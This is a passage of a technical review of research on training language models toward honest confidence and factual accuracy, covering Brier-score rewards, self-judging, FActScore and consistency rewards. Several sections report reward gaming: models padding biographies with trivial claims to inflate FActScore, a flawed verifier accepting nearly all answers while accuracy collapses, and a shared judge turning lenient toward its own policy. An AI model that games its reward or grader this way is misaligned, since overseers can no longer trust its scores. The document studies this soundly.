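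*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence is higher when it is right, which is the more important question for training. Six leading models had to guess which text a teenager had written. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher when they were wrong. The task is narrow, and perhaps the models had little relevant knowledge to draw on, so the result doesn't show that they can't recognise a false date or name. But a confidence figure that is informative for trivia may well be useless on other tasks, and the figure alone doesn't show when.

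### Rewards that make honest confidence pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and admitting doubt earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and changed the reward to

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

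where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts that dates from work on weather forecasting. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$\text{average } r = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the model maximises its average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 60%. Stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while overstating it as 0.9 gives 0.27 and stating full confidence gives 0.20. Understating it as 0.3 also reduces the average reward to 0.27. When $q$ equals $p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

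Both parts of the reward are necessary, because a model trained on the Brier term alone could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues also show that some scoring rules that reward honest confidence can still favour absurd answers. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, while an absurd answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

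They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two passages. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both passages, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
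|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The results in the middle row are what one would expect from a model that always states 100% confidence. Accuracy was 63%, calibration error was the remaining 37%, and the confidence scores did not indicate which answers were right. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made the confidence scores informative, including on tasks outside the training data. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

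Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of the model only to recognise right answers. On maths problems, it was as well calibrated as the self-assessing model and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, the self-assessing model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1, as in the Boardwalk example, with 0.8 for Oasis and 0.4 for The Stone Roses.

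Weighting each sampled answer by the model's stated confidence still gave better accuracy than majority voting across seven test sets. With weighting, a minority answer can win if the model is confident enough in it.

All of this depends on $c$ coming from an answer key. If $c$ came from majority voting instead, the model would be rewarded for stating how likely its answer is to match the majority, not how likely it is to be correct.

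*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses known answers, as does Self-Knowledge Tuning, the judge-training step in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*. *LaSeR* aims to get the model's verdict with less computation. After the model writes a maths solution, the program checks the probability the model assigns to a particular unused token coming next. Before training, this probability is below one in a hundred million. Training raises it after right solutions and keeps it low after wrong ones, by penalising the squared difference between the true reward and a score based on the probability's logarithm. The model then needs no second prompt to judge its solution, and the self-assessment takes at most one extra token. Yang and colleagues also blend the score into the training reward, partly to compensate for answer checkers that misread unusual formats. They report better reasoning as well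 as accurate self-assessment.

### Learning to predict another model's verdict

Explanations and advice have no answer key, so Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, train a model to predict how a stronger model, GPT-5.4, will score its answers. The model rates each of its answers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then rates the same answer on the same scales.

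Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates between two phases. The first uses GRPO with the reward

$$r = 0.7\,q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{d}{9}\right)^2$$

Here $q$ is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings. If $q$ is 0.7 and the predictions are off by two points on average, the reward is 0.67. Perfect predictions would raise it to 0.79. If the program can't parse the self-rating, the reward is −1, however good the answer is.

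In the second phase, the program takes answers from the first phase, replaces the model's ratings with GPT-5.4's, and trains the model to produce those ratings. Only the rating digits count towards the loss, so this phase does not directly train the model to write differently. The program also balances the examples so that the model sees enough of the rare high and low ratings to learn from them.

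Zhang, Shan and colleagues ran 15 rounds over 160 distinct prompts. They compared the result with an adaptation of Damani and colleagues' method, which used the same judge and reward but left out the second phase. That baseline trained on about 5,000 prompts, or 31 times as many. The new method went over each prompt 15 times, so this ratio somewhat overstates how much less training it needed. It made 2,400 passes in total, compared with roughly 10,000 for the baseline, though it had caught up with the baseline after about 800. It also had more information to learn from, because the second phase supplies five exact ratings per answer, while a reward supplies a single number.

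Each model was scored on how well it predicted GPT-5.4's ratings of a test set of assistant answers, using the same formula as the squared term above. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.63, the baseline 0.68 and the new method 0.73, which corresponds to an error of about 1.3 points per rating. GPT-5.4's ratings of the answers also rose slightly. The three models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the rating, and Llama-3-8B gave similar results. Each condition had only one training run.

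The paper's title refers to the untrained model's score of 0.63, which is well above random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat, because GPT-5.4's ratings cluster in the middle of the scale. A model that was always one point off would score 0.79, and a fixed guess near the usual rating might come close to that without any self-knowledge. The untrained model did predict middling scores better than extreme ones. After training, it predicted well across the whole range, which is better evidence that it had learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

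Even a model that perfectly predicted GPT-5.4's ratings might not be able to tell whether its own answers are true. If GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted that The Stone Roses played the Boardwalk first, a model that gave this answer and predicted a high correctness rating would be fully rewarded for both. Agreement among several commercial judges doesn't establish that an answer is correct either, since the judges may make the same mistakes. Zhang, Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement between models, not agreement with people. Their most useful finding is that a small model seems to need a few hundred examples at most to learn to predict a given judge's ratings, which makes the judge's quality the main concern.

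### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, take the main target from the model's own answers. They want the confidence a model states to match how consistently it gives the same answer, and they add a reward adjustment for predicting how well it has done so. Metacognition is the psychological term for monitoring one's own thinking. Training on a question goes as follows:

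1. The model writes 32 answers and states a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, compares each sentence with the policy's other answers. Agreement counts as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5. The average is the sentence's consistency-based confidence.
3. A program finds the share of sentences in which the stated confidence is within 0.1 of the consistency-based confidence. This share is the answer's actual score.
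4. The policy sees the question and its answer again, and predicts on a scale from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its real confidence.
5. The program compares the prediction with the actual score:

$$Z = 1 - (\text{predicted} - \text{actual})^2$$

If the model predicts 0.9 and the actual score is 0.6, the difference is 0.3, its square is 0.09, and $Z$ is 0.91.

The program then adjusts each answer's GRPO advantage. One part of the advantage comes from faithfulness, meaning the match between stated and consistency-based confidence. The rest comes from accuracy, calibration against known answers, and format. When an answer's faithfulness is above the group average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part by $1 + Z$, or 1.91 in this example. Other answers keep their original advantage. Adding 1 prevents a poor prediction from reducing a faithful answer's weight.

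The prediction only affects how much weight an answer gets, and GRPO does not reinforce the text of the prediction. The effect on the weight is small, since a perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2 and one that is off by 0.5 still gives 1.75. The largest change from standard reinforcement learning is therefore that answers with above-average faithfulness get almost double weight. A comparison with standard training can't separate any gain due to this extra weight from any gain due to the self-prediction.

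Liu and colleagues trained four open models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works, many of them obscure. They asked each model to rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then chose equal numbers of questions from the top and bottom of its ratings. They tested the models on ten datasets ranging from trivia to competition maths. The table gives average faithfulness, where 1 means that wording and confidence match perfectly and 0.5 is roughly what a model would get by stating the same confidence every time.

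| Model | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 9% |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 63%", which matches their result for Qwen3-8B. Standard reinforcement learning, the baseline, left that model slightly worse than before training, so the percentage largely reflects the baseline's failure. Choosing the training questions differently raised the baseline from 0.51 to 0.62. The gain for the other three models was 9%, which is a fairer summary of what the method adds when standard training works.

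The method also seems sensitive to its settings. Llama's faithfulness was 0.84 when Liu and colleagues squared the difference in the formula for $Z$, 0.77 when they used the plain difference, 0.62 when they raised it to the power of three quarters, and 0.74 when they raised it to the power of one half. This irregular pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be large compared with a gain of 0.07.

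In a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites each answer, replacing the numbers with phrases that people associate with those levels of confidence, so a sentence marked 0.6 might begin with "probably". Faithfulness stayed about the same after the rewriting. Three graduate students preferred the rewritten answers to those of an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four criteria, including naturalness and helpfulness.

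### Faithful confidence can be wrong

Damani and colleagues trained for factual calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the answers are correct. Liu and colleagues trained mainly for faithful calibration, where stated confidence is compared with how often the model gives the same answer. The two measures match only if the model's most frequent answers are right about as often as it repeats them.

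Suppose a model names The Stone Roses in 90% of its answers to the Boardwalk question. The table shows what happens when it gives that wrong answer at different levels of confidence.

| Confidence stated in The Stone Roses | Gap from the model's own consistency | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

A faithful confidence score, which reflects how consistently a model gives an answer, can mislead readers. A score of 0.9 means that the model nearly always gives that answer, but a reader may take it to mean that the answer is probably true. The score still helps readers spot guesses, because a model's guesses often vary between attempts, but it doesn't help them spot a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

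Liu and colleagues found that one model can be more faithful than another but much less accurate. After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.84 for faithfulness and answered 41% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted to express uncertainty, scored 0.70 but answered 78% correctly. Someone who wants correct answers would be better off with Gemini, even though its wording is a poorer guide to how consistent its answers are.

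Liu and colleagues' training reward included some protection against this by giving weight to correct answers and to calibration against known answers, but each counted for only a twelfth as much as faithfulness. The effect on how well consistency matched accuracy was mixed. Metacognitive feedback produced a lower squared error than standard reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B (0.19 versus 0.26) and Qwen3-1.7B (0.22 versus 0.28), but a higher one for Llama (0.26 versus 0.20) and Qwen3-4B (0.28 versus 0.19).

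Sharpening makes faithful confidence even less informative. A perfectly faithful model that gave its most likely answer to each question almost every time would state nearly full confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

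## Experiments that train on self-rated facts

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang and colleagues ran their biography experiment on Llama-7B and Llama 2 7B, two small open models from Meta that had not been trained as chat assistants. The biographies became more accurate, but most of the gain came after the researchers trained the judge on tens of thousands of questions with known answers.

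### From thirty biographies to preference pairs

For each person in the training set, the process runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 30 biographies. Its prompt includes five example responses from GPT-4, one of which declines to write about an unknown person.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo splits each biography into single claims and writes a question for each claim.
3. The judge, a copy of the same Llama model, sees each question with the claim as its proposed answer, and gives a P(True).
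4. A program averages the scores within each biography and ranks the 30 biographies.
5. The program marks the top group as preferred and pairs each member of it with every biography outside it.
6. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

Suppose the prompt asks for a biography of Noel Gallagher, the Oasis guitarist, and the model writes two short ones. Both include the correct claim that he was born in Manchester. Biography A also includes the correct claim that he wrote "Wonderwall". Biography B includes the false claim that he was a roadie for The Stone Roses; he worked for the Inspiral Carpets.

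| Biography | Question | Claim | P(True) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Where was Noel Gallagher born? | Manchester | 0.9 | |
| A | Who wrote "Wonderwall"? | Noel Gallagher | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| B | Where was Noel Gallagher born? | Manchester | 0.9 | |
| B | Which band did he work for as a roadie? | The Stone Roses | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Biography A scores higher, so DPO makes it more likely relative to B. If the judge had given the Stone Roses story 0.9, B would have scored higher. A third biography with only the birthplace would score 0.9, more than either A or B.

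If the model writes $M$ biographies and the program marks a share $\alpha$ of them as preferred, the number of pairs is $\alpha M \times (1-\alpha)M$, less any ties. For example, ten biographies with the top 20% preferred give 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Zhang and colleagues used 30 biographies per person. They preferred the top 30% for Llama-7B, which gives 9 × 21 = 189 pairs per person, and the top half for Llama 2, which gives 15 × 15 = 225. Even with only 50 people in the training set, this gives roughly 10,000 pairs for each model. Many pairs contain biographies with similar scores, because even the lowest-ranked preferred biography is paired with the one just below it.

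### Self-Knowledge Tuning

Zhang and colleagues gave the judge extra training, called Self-Knowledge Tuning. They used 49,862 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests for language models. The model answered each question 30 times, producing about 2.5 million answers. A separate small language model compared each answer with the reference answer and labelled it right if the two meant the same.

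The judge then learned to give the correct verdict on each one. If $p_+$ is the probability it gives to the correct verdict and $p_-$ the probability it gives to the incorrect one, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(\log p_+ - \log p_-) = -\log \frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

If an answer is right and the judge gives "True" a probability of 0.8 and "False" 0.2, its loss is 0.22. With the probabilities reversed, the loss is 1.61. The loss rewards calibration as well as correct verdicts. If 60% of the answers that look alike to the judge are right, its average loss is lowest when it gives each of them a P(True) of 0.6. This loss is the logarithmic score, which can favour absurd answers, but that doesn't matter here because the judge doesn't choose which answers it rates.

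The training data keep repeated answers, which Zhang and colleagues say improves calibration. Suppose 18 of the 30 answers to the Boardwalk question are "Oasis", which is correct, and the other 12 are spread over six wrong names. With repeats kept, 60% of the examples are correct. Removing them would lower that share to one in seven, and the judge would probably become too sceptical of the answers this model usually gives.

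The tuned copy serves only as the judge. DPO starts from the original model, so what the judge learned from the answer keys affects the policy only through how the judge ranks the policy's biographies.

### What FActScore counts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to test the biographies. It splits a text into single facts and calculates the percentage that a chosen source, usually Wikipedia, supports. A biography with 8 supported facts out of 20 scores 40%. A model's score is the average over its biographies, leaving out any prompts it declined to answer.

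Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model check each fact against them. Its estimates of a model's overall score came within 2% of the human ones. Human checkers gave ChatGPT an overall score of 58% in 2023, with scores ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those at the start.

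FActScore measures precision but not recall, so false claims lower the score and missing ones don't. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by including fewer facts or declining to answer more often. Every fact also has equal weight, so a birthplace counts as much as whatever made the person famous. A true fact that isn't in Wikipedia counts as an error.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, show how far a model can exploit this. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human gets a perfect score, and models trained to produce obvious or repetitive claims can exceed 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. To prevent this, *CORE* counts only informative claims that don't duplicate one another. Because FActScore checks facts one at a time, it can also give a high score to a biography that merges two people. *Merging Facts, Crafting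 Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley in which some facts belong to a man in American football and others to a swimmer of the same name.

Average P(True) has almost the same structure as FActScore. Any trick that raises one without adding knowledge, such as padding a biography with safe claims, is likely to raise the other. FActScore improvements therefore need to be read alongside the number of claims.

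### Results for the two Llama models

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on biographies of 100 other people and averaged three runs.

| Model and judge | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, untrained | 30.72 | 7.70 | 16.92 |
| Trained with plain P(True) | 31.33 | 6.21 | 13.19 |
| Trained with the tuned judge | 38.28 | 8.54 | 13.49 |
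| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 40.54 | 8.84 | 12.65 |
| Trained with plain P(True) | 42.73 | 8.46 | 11.17 |
| Trained with the tuned judge | 46.50 | 12.12 | 14.44 |

With the tuned judge, the policy raised its score without writing much less. Llama-7B made slightly fewer claims than before, and Llama 2 made about a quarter more. GPT-4 also preferred the Llama 2 biographies to those from plain P(True) for helpfulness and naturalness as well as factuality. A smaller share of Llama 2's claims was wrong after training, but its errors per biography rose from 12.65 to 14.44. Even at the best score in the table, more than half of the claims were unsupported.

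The multiple-choice results look more impressive. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 25.60% to 45.48% for Llama-7B and from 28.90% to 44.10% for Llama 2. Plain P(True) reached 36.59% and 43.15% respectively. The method was different here, since the questions came with answer options and the policy didn't generate any text. DPO used 41 questions to train the policy to label the option the judge rated highest as true and the others as false. In the test, the program chose the option with the highest P(True).

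Much of this gain may have come from practice with the True/False format. In a separate analysis of Llama 2 on TruthfulQA, plain P(True) ranked the right option first 33% of the time and the tuned judge 44% of the time, yet the models trained on their judgements scored within a point of each other. If the judgements had been the main cause of the gain, the more accurate judge should have produced a clearly better model.

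For short written answers on TruthfulQA, the share that was both truthful and informative rose from 26.90% to 45.75% for Llama-7B and from 39.04% to 53.42% for Llama 2, according to a version of GPT-3 trained as a grader. The tuned judge mattered more on this task, since with plain P(True) the share of Llama 2's answers that were truthful fell from 50.41% to 44.52%.

Zhang and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well the Llama 2 judge told right options from wrong ones in five question sets. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

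| Question set | AUROC, plain P(True) | AUROC, tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Without tuning, the judge was close to guessing on medicine (MedQA) and misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and it was still weak on both after tuning. On MedQA it probably lacked the knowledge. TruthfulQA is harder to fix, because its wrong answers are common misconceptions that the training text presumably repeats, and a judge that has learned a misconception will tend to rate it as correct. Zhang and colleagues read 100 wrong answers from the trained Llama 2 and found superstitions, such as black cats bringing bad luck. Other answers accepted a false premise,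 including one that treated a fraudulent paper as having confirmed a link between a vaccine and autism.

### How much help came from outside

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as working "without the need for external knowledge or human intervention". This is fair in a narrow sense, because nobody checked the training biographies and the policy was given no reference answers. But the judge was trained on reference answers to 82,362 questions, most of them based on Wikipedia, which is also FActScore's source, so its training covered much the same kind of fact as the test.

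The comparison with plain P(True) gives a rough idea of how much the answer keys contributed. For Llama-7B, the weaker model, unaided verdicts account for 0.6 of the 7.6 points gained, and tuning the judge with the answer keys added the other 7.0 (92%). For Llama 2, unaided verdicts account for 2.2 of the 6.0 points gained, and tuning added 3.8 (63%). Larger models might need less outside help because their P(True) is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more, but tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

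GPT-3.5 split the biographies into claims and wrote the questions, but it did not judge any of the claims. In a check of 208 claims from ten biographies, all but eight were unambiguous and every question was sound. Neither Llama model did this work for itself, so the plain P(True) results also relied on a stronger model.

### Agreement in place of P(True)

A few months earlier, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had run a similar experiment with consistency-based confidence in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). GPT-3.5 again split each text into claims and wrote the questions. Llama-7B then answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped matching answers. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group.

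Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that this score ignores the claim itself. Suppose a biography states that Noel Gallagher worked for The Stone Roses, but 18 of the 20 fresh answers name the Inspiral Carpets. The largest group has 90% of the answers, so the false claim scores 0.9. The score measures only whether the model has a settled answer to the question. With P(True), the judge at least sees the claim.

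Tian and colleagues compared this signal with an outside one, a program's ranking of texts by FActScore, using Wikipedia. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and paired biographies of the same person whenever their scores differed, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They did the same with answers to medical questions, and tested on new people and new medical conditions.

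| Model and training signal | Correct claims, biographies | Errors per biography | Correct claims, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B before preference training | 56.8% | 12.16 | 63.0% |
| Agreement among samples | 78.3% | 2.94 | 64.2% |
| Wikipedia check | 81.2% | 3.75 | 70.7% |
| Llama 2 7B before preference training | 70.1% | 5.19 | 63.5% |
| Agreement among samples | 84.6% | 2.06 | 70.4% |
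| Wikipedia check | 89.5% | 2.00 | 78.3% |

For biographies, training on agreement produced most of the gain that training on the Wikipedia check did. Some of that gain came from leaving things out, as the number of correct claims fell from 13.78 to 10.59 for Llama-7B and from 12.19 to 11.31 for Llama 2. With the Wikipedia check, correct claims rose in both models. Training on agreement helped much less with medical answers, where Llama-7B's errors increased slightly. Human fact-checkers found Llama-7B's biographies 85% correct after training on the Wikipedia check, up from 58% before. Tian and colleagues report no human check of the version trained on agreement.

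When Zhang and colleagues ran the agreement method themselves, it scored only 30.92 for Llama-7B and 42.71 for Llama 2, well below their tuned judge. They note that their small number of training prompts may explain the difference from Tian and colleagues' results. Their prompts covered 50 people, about a sixth as many as Tian and colleagues used, and the starting scores suggest that their test was also harder. The tuned judge was used with the same 50 people, but it had also been tuned on the 82,362 questions.

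Plain P(True) is the fairer comparison because, like agreement, it uses no answer keys. It scored 31.33 and 42.73, practically the same as agreement. Zhang and colleagues had argued that asking a model to evaluate a claim should reveal more of its knowledge than sampling does. In biographies, that advantage appeared only after the judge was trained on known answers.

### Cheaper scores and outside labels

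Chen and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 from the process. They treated each sentence as one claim and used a small separate model to group similar sentences from 30 answers to the same question. A sentence gets 1 point if it is in a group of at least two and loses 1 point if it stands alone. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. Scoring the answers to one question takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and checks every claim.

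The share of correct claims in biographies by Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 41.7% to 51.8%, while the number of claims fell from 88 to 67. That works out to about 37 correct claims before and 35 after, so nearly all the gain came from dropping errors. Llama 3 8B improved only from 55.9% to 58.0%, but made more claims. Averaged over two tests and both models, the method scored 1.95 points higher than training on claims checked against Wikipedia. Brevity alone did not explain the results. When Chen and colleagues preferred the shortest answer instead, Phi-3-mini cut its biographies to 11 claims and still scored only 42.8%.

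A second round of training raised Phi-3-mini's agreement score from 1.27 to 2.30, but its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting to the training questions. The result resembles the decline He and colleagues found with majority-vote rewards.

Other researchers have returned to outside labels. *Mask-DPO* (2025) uses a separate model trained to detect false statements, and *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds a true-or-false label to each answer in ordinary preference data. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) addresses the trade-off between accuracy and detail by training a model to meet a requested level of accuracy, so a user can ask for a longer biography with a higher risk of errors or a shorter, safer one.

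### Training on what the model believes

*FLAME* (2024) found that outside text and outside labels had different effects when used in DPO. Training towards answers from a model that could look things up made the policy hallucinate more, even though those answers were more accurate than its own. Using FActScore to rank the policy's own answers instead made the policy more accurate.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2). It compared two sources of text for ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example texts. One source was Wikipedia. The other was the model itself, which wrote ten texts about each subject. Another model split these texts into claims, and a filter removed the claims it judged false. A further model merged the remaining claims into a new text, or substituted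 a refusal if there were none.

The external filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that kept a claim if the Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations as the model processes a claim to predict whether the claim is true. The study uses "beliefs" to mean this probe's predictions, not P(True) verdicts. The researchers trained the probes on MiniCheck's labels for claims about 151 to 250 separate subjects in each domain. The method therefore also relied on an outside check, though with far fewer labels than Self-Knowledge Tuning.

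Shorter texts tend to be more accurate, so the researchers kept the same number of claims in each version of a training text. They then tested the models on new subjects and graded the output with MiniCheck. The table gives the average share of supported claims across the three models.

| Training text | Biographies | Plot summaries | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 29.9% | 37.1% |
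| Wikipedia | 41.3% | 27.2% | 49.9% |
| Model's own, random claims kept | 46.3% | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| Model's own, claims Wikipedia supports | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.8% |
| Model's own, claims the probe accepts | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.9% |

Claims the probe accepted made the best training data for every model in every domain, although only 63.5–85.6% of them had support in Wikipedia. They beat Wikipedia-supported claims by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. Using the model's own text mattered more than the choice of filter. In two of the three domains, even randomly selected claims from the model were better training data than Wikipedia.

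The proposed explanation is that Wikipedia articles include facts that are unfamiliar to the model. Training on them also teaches it to state precise details that it can't reliably recall, so it invents them when it writes about a new subject. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) had likewise found that unfamiliar training examples shape how a model responds to questions it can't reliably answer. The probe may remove unfamiliar claims even when they are true. In support of this, the probe's advantage over Wikipedia checking was generally largest for subjects that appear rarely in a large collection of web text. For Mistral's biographies, the advantage was about three times as large in the rarest quarter of subjects as in the most common quarter, though the medical terms showed no such pattern.

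Vagueness may explain part of the result. For the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the claims that only the probe accepted included that he died and that he published books, while those that only MiniCheck accepted included that he became a professor at the University of Halle. Across all models and domains, the claims that only the probe accepted were shorter. The researchers controlled the number of claims but not how much information each contained, so the probe could have gained by favouring statements that are hard to get wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' examples. The probe had also learned from the same checker that graded the test. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), which examined MiniCheck among others, suggests that superficial features of a text can influence such checkers.

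Results on TriviaQA, where each answer is a single fact and can't easily become vaguer, fit both explanations. Training on Wikipedia-based answers cut Mistral's accuracy from 68% to 44%, as the familiarity account predicts. But the probe no longer beat external checking, scoring 71.0% against 72.9%, and the order was the same for Llama 2. The differences between the probe and external checking are too small to show which explanation is right.

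All the trained models produced much less detail. Before training, Mistral's biographies contained about 63 claims, of which roughly 19 were supported. After training on claims the probe accepted, they contained between 10 and 11, with 8 supported, and the model declined to write 29% of the time, up from 1%. Two annotators rated 100 of its biographies for detail, and both gave full marks to 37. One of the least detailed biographies consisted only of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

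The gains did carry over to other subjects. Mistral scored 68.6% on biographies after training only on plot summaries, though it declined to write 45% of them. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) had found the opposite with preference training. Pairs made from biographies improved Llama 3 8B on new biographies, but nearly every training algorithm did poorly on other kinds of question. The two studies used different training methods and tests, so the contrast doesn't show that imitation transfers better. A model could carry over a general habit of stating less when unsure from plots to people, but not knowledge of particular facts. If it knows nothing about a subject, training on its own beliefs can at most teach it to decline.

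## Reinforcement learning for accuracy, with self-checking and with search

In the biography experiments, the judge rated answers from the starting model once, and DPO then trained on a fixed set of pairs. Suppose training stops the policy from writing that Noel Gallagher was a roadie for The Stone Roses, but it starts naming the Happy Mondays instead. None of the pairs contains the new mistake, so nothing discourages it. Online reinforcement learning scores fresh answers from the policy at every step, so the training signal keeps up with the policy's errors.

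Online training also reinforces the judge's errors, because any answer that earns an undeserved reward becomes more common in the next batch. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one 14-billion-parameter model towards a high FActScore, once with DPO on fixed pairs and once with online GRPO. DPO raised the score from 48.7% to 53.0%, and GRPO raised it to 57.6%. But on a separate set of questions, GPT-4.1 rated the DPO model's answers better than the starting model's 47.2% of the time, and the GRPO model's only 29.6% of the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a flawed checker came to accept 99.4% of answers while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

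### The policy as its own fact-checker

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, have the policy judge its own answers against Wikipedia passages. The policy splits its answer into single statements and compares each one with passages retrieved by a search program. It labels each statement as correct, correct but hedged, wrong, wrong but hedged, or vague, which means that the passages don't show whether the statement is true. It also rates how informative each statement is from 1 to 5.

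Correct statements receive a positive reward, and false or unverifiable ones receive a negative reward. Each reward is multiplied by a factor that depends on how informative the statement is. Each sentence also receives a bonus for the information it contains, which discourages the policy from refusing or saying very little. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the total information in the sentence, so padding the sentence with more statements soon adds little to the bonus.

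The program rewards each statement for its truth and places that reward at the end of the words that made the statement. If a biography is right about Manchester and wrong about The Stone Roses, training can penalise the second claim without penalising the first. Averaged over three tests, Llama-3.1-8B's FActScore rose from 0.639 to 0.686 with rewards for single statements, but only to 0.647 with one combined reward for the whole answer. Tian and colleagues' DPO method reached 0.645 on the same model.

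Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.638 to 0.668, partly by becoming more cautious. It attempted 59% of the biographies, down from 73%, and correct claims per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5. Llama's declines were smaller. On HotpotQA, the only dataset it had trained on, it made more correct claims than before and slightly fewer false ones.

Wen and colleagues also tried other judges. Replacing the changing judge with a frozen copy of the starting model made no difference to Qwen's average and lowered Llama's from 0.686 to 0.675. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, errors grew much faster when the judge changed with the policy. The Wikipedia passages may explain the difference, since a judge that is given the relevant text relies less on what it learned in training. The choice of judge had a larger effect on detail. Llama's biographies averaged 6.8 correct claims when Qwen judged its answers and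 17.3 when Llama judged its own, although the FActScores were close.

Sharing weights between policy and judge looks riskier without such passages. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that a shared judge can become more lenient towards the policy's own answers. With several safeguards, one version of the method raised an instruction-following score from 73.89% to 74.77%. The safeguards need tuning, because penalising leniency too strongly can stop the judge from accepting good answers.

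### Judging with no outside information

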